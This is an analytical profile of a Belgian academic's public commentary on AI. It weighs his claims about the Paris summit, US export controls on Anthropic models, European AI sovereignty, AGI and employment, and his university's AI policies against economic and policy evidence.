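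He warned that millions of people could lose their jobs, that disinformation could spread widely enough to undermine democracy, and that AI could make decisions nobody understands or controls. He thought no country could deal with these risks alone. The clearest example is his question of how to prevent certain systems from being built at all, since a ban in one country achieves little if a company can build the same system in another.

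He wrote that governments in Paris instead asked who would own AI and who was ahead. All countries can benefit from avoiding a shared danger, but they can't all be ahead, so a government that treats AI as a strategic asset has less reason to cooperate. Ginis expected less transparency, weaker regulation and more deals behind closed doors. He also expected the technology to be safe in the short term for the states that own it, rather than for humanity.

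He also blamed his own profession. Some scientists warn about criminals and authoritarian regimes misusing AI, others about systems that act on their own, and others about systems that become too intelligent. Sceptics, in his view, underestimate what current models can do. With every camp represented in Paris, politicians could choose the one that suited them. About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the International AI Safety Report less than two weeks earlier. The report supports part of his argument, as it describes wide disagreement among experts over how likely people are to lose control of AI. But the first three camps don't contradict each other. Someone can fear both criminals and systems that act on their own, and testing models before release would help with both.

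Ginis's harshest judgement was that the summit produced "zero concrete action or consensus" (in VUB's English translation). That isn't literally true. About 60 countries, including Belgium, China and India, signed a declaration together with the EU and the African Union Commission. They agreed to make AI open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, to avoid market concentration, and to pay attention to AI's energy use and its effects on work. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million.

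At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. Several did so, including Meta and Microsoft in early February 2025. These documents were voluntary, but they dealt directly with the dangers that Ginis said everyone had ignored.

Most of the other evidence supports his view. The declaration was not binding and set no limits on what companies may build. Neither the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, nor Britain signed it. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The European Commission announced a plan at the summit to raise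 €200 billion for AI investment, which fits Ginis's description of a race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity.

The French organisers, who had never promised the meeting Ginis wanted, called it an "Action Summit" and deliberately widened the agenda to jobs, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. They argued that the earlier meetings had focused too narrowly on speculative dangers and had left out most of the world. India co-chaired the summit, and representatives of about 100 countries attended. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing happened, but a weaker one to his complaint about priorities, because the summits were the main regular forum in which the United States and China discussed extreme risks with other governments.

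Ginis was also careless with one of the two forecasts he cited. He wrote that Amodei predicted superintelligence by 2027 at the latest. But in his statement on the summit, Amodei said that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

The column ends with an appeal to look up and name what is happening. Ginis called the threat real and the acceleration dangerous, but he proposed no specific rule, such as a mandatory test, a licence or a threshold above which companies must stop. He also didn't mention the AI Act, although its rules for the most capable general-purpose models were due to apply six months later. Those rules require developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and by default they cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act is hard to reconcile with his claim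 that Paris was all publicity and power struggles, since the EU had already passed a law on part of what he feared. But the Act's limits support his point about cooperation, because the EU can't stop an American or Chinese company from building a model that it never offers in Europe.

### Europe without the best models

In June 2026 the contest between states that Ginis had described affected Belgian users directly. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, an American legal-affairs outlet, October 2026). Europeans learned of it the next morning. After the weekend, Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken wrote in De Standaard that Washington had wanted to limit one of the models, Fable 5, to American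 citizens, and that Anthropic had taken it offline for all customers.

The three writers called it "simply impossible" for Europe to build a model that could compete at the top, though many people on social media had concluded that it had to build its own. One reason was the shortage of chips. They argued that a government that reserves the best AI for its own citizens is unlikely to sell foreigners the chips to train a rival, and they saw the shortage as the main reason China had not caught up.

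Their other reason was that the best models help to develop their successors. This is the idea behind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do the same. It could make a latecomer fall further behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's model scores 100 and the follower's 80. If both improve by 5 per cent a month, the follower stays at 80 per cent of the leader's score. But suppose better models also speed up the work, so that the monthly improvement is proportional to the score, with 5 per cent at 100 and 4 per cent at 80. After a year the scores are about 227 and 147, and the follower has dropped to 65 per cent. The real effect could be weaker, because followers also learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers or training on its models' answers.

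Ginis also discussed the subject on *Laat*, a late-evening programme of the Flemish public broadcaster, after Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement. According to VUB's short, undated summary of the VRT NWS interview, he explained why AI safety would enter a new phase once systems could improve themselves, and why both researchers and governments should think carefully about the rules for the most advanced models.

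Ginis and colleagues cited Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which were struggling to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, as evidence that the gap is hard to close. The examples are strong because all three companies have more money and chips than any European developer. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, briefly led an independent ranking of models in July 2025. In the lab's own corrected mathematics test, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking came second according to the better judge, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One mathematics benchmark can't settle who leads overall, but on this evidence "impossible" is too strong, and "very unlikely within a few years" would have been enough for their argument.

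A European model could also be useful without being the best. According to TNO's *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026), supporters want to make Europe more competitive and less vulnerable to disruption, and to base the technology on "European values", though it is often unclear how developers would build those values in. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is itself helping to develop GPT-NL, a Dutch language model with a starting budget of €13.5 million. A model on that budget is not expected to rival Anthropic's. The aim is a model that a hospital or ministry can run on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off.

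The column doesn't really answer this argument. Ginis and his two co-authors treated independence as a choice between matching the Americans and isolating Europe, but a government can buy the best American model and keep a weaker one in reserve. How useful the reserve is depends on how far behind it is. If, as they believed, those who use the most advanced systems first will build a lead across the economy, a year-old model would be a poor substitute, though it might be adequate for translating documents or answering routine questions.

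They proposed that Europe give up full sovereignty in exchange for mutual dependence. They wanted Europe to seek an agreement with the United States that guarantees access, puts the models on servers in Europe, includes joint safety tests and sets emergency procedures so that allies aren't suddenly cut off. European governments should take a common position and enlist the American companies, which don't want to lose one of their largest export markets. This proposal is much more specific than the Paris column. But European servers alone would not have helped in June, because the order applied to Anthropic, which would have had to obey it wherever its servers were. Europe would also need a legal right to keep a model running, and probably a copy that the company couldn't withdraw.

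The three pointed to two organisations that could give Washington a reason to keep such an agreement. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Imec, a research centre in Leuven, has chipmaking expertise and one of ASML's scarce newer machines, whose optics collect light over a wider angle and can print even finer lines. Without EUV machines, chipmakers could not expand production of the processors that American AI companies need.

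ASML is a slow and awkward lever, though. Washington can cut off access to a model in a day, while a halt to new machines would take months or years to affect the supply of AI chips, because existing machines would keep working. The machines also contain American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against ASML itself. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. The three writers conceded that Europe's present levers were "far from sufficient" and said it needed more, including in energy and computing power.

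In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the Paris company that develops Europe's best-known language models. A stronger Mistral could help the strategy in the column, since Europe would have a better negotiating position if it could manage for a while without American models.

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the order. That was too short to show whether the countries that use such systems first pull ahead, and American customers had gained no lead from Fable 5 because Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone. The underlying risk remained after the return. Lawfare's analysis describes the American arrangements as a licensing system in practice, although that June's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

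## What does he say about work and education, and what has he done at his own university?

Ginis expects AI to change nearly all office work, whoever controls the best models. He gave his reasons in an undated interview with VUB that refers to 2025 as the current year.

### Automating the person

Ginis said that new machines have put people out of work for centuries, but that so far the shocks have always been local and temporary, and prosperity has risen. He doubts that AGI will follow this pattern, because earlier machines automated a task, whereas "AGI is about automating the person performing the task". A weaver replaced by a mechanical loom could look for work that looms couldn't do. If a system can do any job on a screen, it can also do the new screen job that a redundant employee might retrain for. Ginis expected big changes in fields such as law, software, marketing, science and journalism,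 and thought plumbers and nurses were in a good position.

He also said that AGI had already arrived for knowledge work on a screen. In his view, current systems could apply what they had learned across different fields, use tools, reason and correct themselves, but still lacked physical skill. He complained that sceptics change their requirements whenever a model does something new.

Sceptics could reply that Ginis also changed the standard, by lowering it. His definition requires AGI to match humans at any cognitive task on a screen, but when he declared that it had arrived, he used a list of abilities that doesn't specify how good a system must be at each. He also said that understanding context, coordinating with other people and taking responsibility would remain human work, though office workers do much of that on a screen. In the same interview he said that AGI "is coming, whether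 we want it or not". He suggested that people agree now on what AI must do to count as AGI, which would settle such arguments, but he didn't propose any criteria.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions "semantic disagreements" over AGI and cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that AI able to do all human tasks would bring explosive growth. No such growth has occurred, but this is only weak evidence against Ginis, because he left out physical work and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

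Part of his case rests on "emergent properties", abilities that appear suddenly as developers enlarge a model, although nobody trained it for them. His most striking example was that ChatGPT can identify where on Earth a patch of grass is from a photo. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a ten-digit answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

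| Chance of getting one digit right (%) | Chance of getting all ten right (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 34.9 |
| 99 | 90.4 |

The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The steady improvement helps explain the jump, though the ability is still real. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so a model can become useful quite suddenly even if it has improved gradually.

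Ginis also made progress sound more abrupt than it was. He said that four years earlier GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, could barely form a proper sentence. But when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it could already write several coherent paragraphs. As for the grass, the web has many photos labeled with place names, so a model that learned from them had relevant training, even if nobody set out to teach it geography.

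### Bread and software

To judge which jobs are at risk, Ginis asks whether people would want more of what the job produces. A baker who can suddenly bake a hundred times more bread will struggle to sell it. He thought the same was partly true of journalism, because readers' time is limited. But he expected demand for supportive software or extra diagnostic tools to take longer to satisfy.

Economists call this the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in a footnote to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of American payrolls, that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on this elasticity. In a simple model, AI lets each worker produce *a* times as much and the price falls in proportion. Sales then grow by a factor of *a*^ε, where ε is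 the elasticity, and the number of workers changes by a factor of *a*^(ε−1). If productivity doubles and ε is 0.5, as it might be for bread, about 29 per cent of the jobs disappear. If ε is 1.5, the number of jobs grows by about 41 per cent.

The test assumes that the work still needs a human baker. If AI automates everything the worker does, as Ginis also predicts, extra demand leads to more computing but no extra jobs. For programmers, he proposed a new role as "strategic bridge-builder". Language models are hard to fit into organisations, which he described as chaotic tangles of processes that grew up over time, and someone has to understand both the models and the organisation.

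He left open whether software is like bread. Citing "current indicators", he said that AI would write 90 per cent of all code in 2025, but that people were also producing more code than ever. The 90 per cent figure was probably too high for programming as a whole. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Their estimate covers only one programming language, and coding tools have improved since.

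In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) but only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that users can install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the stages that still depend on people, such as code review.

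They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release has not, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. So consumer apps look rather like bread, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. Their data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the unmet demand may be.

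The employment figures are mixed as well. The number of programmers in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly than before. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

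The gap remains when the economists leave out computer occupations, so it isn't limited to software jobs. It is concentrated where people use AI to replace human tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. This fits Ginis's view that context and coordination are harder to automate. He also mentioned pessimists who expect half of all entry-level office jobs to disappear within years, but the data don't show losses close to that size. The data also don't prove that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

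### Growth, income and what to study

Ginis told VUB that OpenAI's chief economist expected productivity gains from AGI to bring a "wealth explosion", with American GDP up by 10 per cent by the end of 2026. He was right to add that this might be an overestimate. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That adds up to about 1.6 per cent in six months, so 10 per cent for the year would need more than 8 per cent from the other two quarters. *The U.S. Economy* (Athreya, 2026) reported in October, before the strong third-quarter figures came out, that private forecasters expected about 2.1 per cent for the whole of 2026. Some of the growth also comes from spending on AI, such as building data centres and buying software, rather than from the productivity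 gains in the forecast.

Economists disagree about what will happen later. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI to improve a great deal but GDP to stay close to its historical trend until 2030. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects a productivity gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18 per cent a year.

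Ginis was more interested in who would get the extra wealth. He asked how it could reach people who lose their jobs, and not just "a club of multi-billionaires". He noted that some of the strongest believers in AGI, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, advocate a guaranteed minimum income, and said that Belgium urgently needed to debate the idea. He didn't endorse a particular scheme or say who would pay for it. Belgium already has a means-tested minimum income, so the debate would have to be about something broader. Paying for it could be difficult if most of the profits go to American companies, which Belgium can tax only in part.

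He advised people choosing a degree to study whatever interests them most, including art history. He expects a revival of the ancient Greek idea that education should develop the person, and said that preparing students for a career is a fairly recent aim. But medieval universities already trained lawyers and physicians, and the Greeks who could afford a long education mostly didn't need a wage. His advice makes sense if nobody can predict which jobs will last, but it is riskier for students without family money while the minimum income is still only being debated. He also said research shows that young people with a degree in a subject like art history get better results from AI generators than those with more applied training, but he didn't name the research.

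### Do Belgians use AI for the wrong things?

On 26 February 2026, Ginis argued in De Standaard that Belgians use AI widely but not deeply. About one in three employees uses it at work, slightly more than the European average, but mostly to rewrite an email, summarise a text or look something up. He wrote that people who give AI small tasks conclude that it is good only for small tasks and see no reason to change how they work. He asked readers what they would do with fifty intelligent assistants, and told them to try AI on a real problem.

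His main evidence was OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which the model produces more of when users ask for analysis, planning or code. He conceded that OpenAI was perhaps "not a neutral source". Belgium scored below the European average, and Poland, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Spain scored higher.

The count is a poor measure of what Belgian employees do. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) gives the figure for the median user of ChatGPT Plus, a subscription for individuals, so it leaves out people who use the free version, a company licence or a rival product. The differences between EU countries are also modest. The highest was about 40 per cent above the lowest, so even if Belgium came last, its median subscriber would be at most 29 per cent below the EU average.

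Income may explain some of the ranking. In OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. OpenAI warns that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay for Plus there may be unusually heavy users. The same effect could explain why Latvia ranks ahead of Belgium, and it would fit the results for the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where many people use ChatGPT but the typical subscriber uses fewer tokens.

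Even a perfect token count would measure how much computing the model did, not the value of its answer. The o3-mini study by Ginis's own group had already shown that more tokens don't necessarily mean better answers. If a government set a target for tokens, the count would become a worse measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. OpenAI calls the measure "only one proxy" and also looks at which tasks and tools people choose. Ginis similarly recommended that policymakers find out what people use AI for, and his recommendation is sound even without the token figures.

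He also cited Belgium's High Council for Employment, which found that 39 per cent of workers felt they needed stronger AI skills, while 14 per cent had taken any AI training in the past year. So at least a quarter of workers felt that need but had taken no training in that time. Courses may meet only part of the need, though. In an interview with VUB about its AI policy, Ginis said people have to find out for themselves how to work with a language model, much as they would with a personal assistant.

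### AI policy at VUB

Ginis is VUB's Special Envoy for Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Strategic Policy Preparation. The Pioneers Podcast calls him the rector's "Academic Commissioner for AI and Data". The rector, Jan Danckaert, co-wrote the Cherenkov paper with him. Much of the early work was lectures and sessions where staff could try AI tools. He prefers small, well-defined projects to large software systems because a new model can make a system obsolete within six months.

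The best-known project is an AI scan of all 4,684 of the university's course descriptions, which include how lecturers assess their students. In February 2025 the AI rated the assessment methods in 54 per cent of them as vulnerable to AI fraud. VUB sent each lecturer recommendations, and a second scan a few months later found 40 per cent vulnerable, about 650 fewer courses if the total stayed the same. Staff then approached programmes that set many written assignments.

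Ginis told VUB that the university had previously relied on samples and anecdotes for this kind of check, so the scan is a better way to find courses that need attention. But it covered only course descriptions, not the exams themselves. A lecturer could respond to the recommendations by rewriting the description without changing the exam, and another might already question students about their essays without mentioning it in the description. VUB's account doesn't include how often human reviewers agreed with the AI's ratings. The 54 per cent figure also measures the opportunity to cheat rather than how many students do.

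VUB has stricter rules for students than for researchers, who may use AI tools freely if they carry out certain checks. Ginis explained that research exists to solve a problem, so everyone would celebrate a cancer treatment that a language model helped to develop. Students write a master's thesis for what they learn by writing it. The distinction is sensible, but it is harder to apply to doctoral students, who are both doing research and learning how to do it.

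His teaching shows what he means by using AI for things people didn't do before. He teaches mathematics to first-year groups of around 800 students, who used to take two multiple-choice tests a year. They now take six full written tests per semester, by hand and in class. A language model reads the anonymised papers and summarises the most common mistakes. If 60 per cent of students still struggle with logarithmic differentiation, he knows to explain it again. Misreading a few papers would hardly change the summary, so this is a safer use than letting the model grade individuals. He gave no results on whether the students learn more.

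His team also uses AI to prepare the files when students appeal against decisions on their studies. Appeals rose from around 450 to more than 730 in a year. Legal staff check the AI's summaries, and a committee hears and decides every admissible case. This avoids the main problem he and Mazijn had described in De Tijd, that nobody looks again at the people the software rejects.

Tim Brys, an AI researcher at VUB and co-author of a book on staying human among machines, is much more wary of AI in education. He told VUB that students need the repetitive work they are tempted to hand over to AI, because cramming, summarising and struggling with new material give them the foundation for original thought. He said they should become experts first and use AI afterwards, when they can tell whether it is misleading them. He saw nothing wrong with going back to exams on paper.

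In De Standaard, Brys proposed that universities keep AI at a distance until better tools exist. He relied on a Brookings Institution study whose researchers interviewed hundreds of people in fifty countries, reviewed 400 academic studies and concluded that the risks of AI in education currently outweigh the benefits. He would accept a specialised chatbot that questions students instead of answering them.

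Ginis shares some of this concern. He told VUB that people lose skills they don't use, like drivers who always follow Google Maps. In his own course, the students write by hand while the lecturer uses the AI. He and Brys differ on what to do before there is evidence. VUB already offers lecturers ready-made modules that teach students to use AI as a personal tutor, whereas Brys wants proof of the benefit first. Brys's point about expertise also applies to the fifty assistants in Ginis's column. When Ginis's group proved a conjecture with ChatGPT, trained mathematicians had to find and repair the errors.
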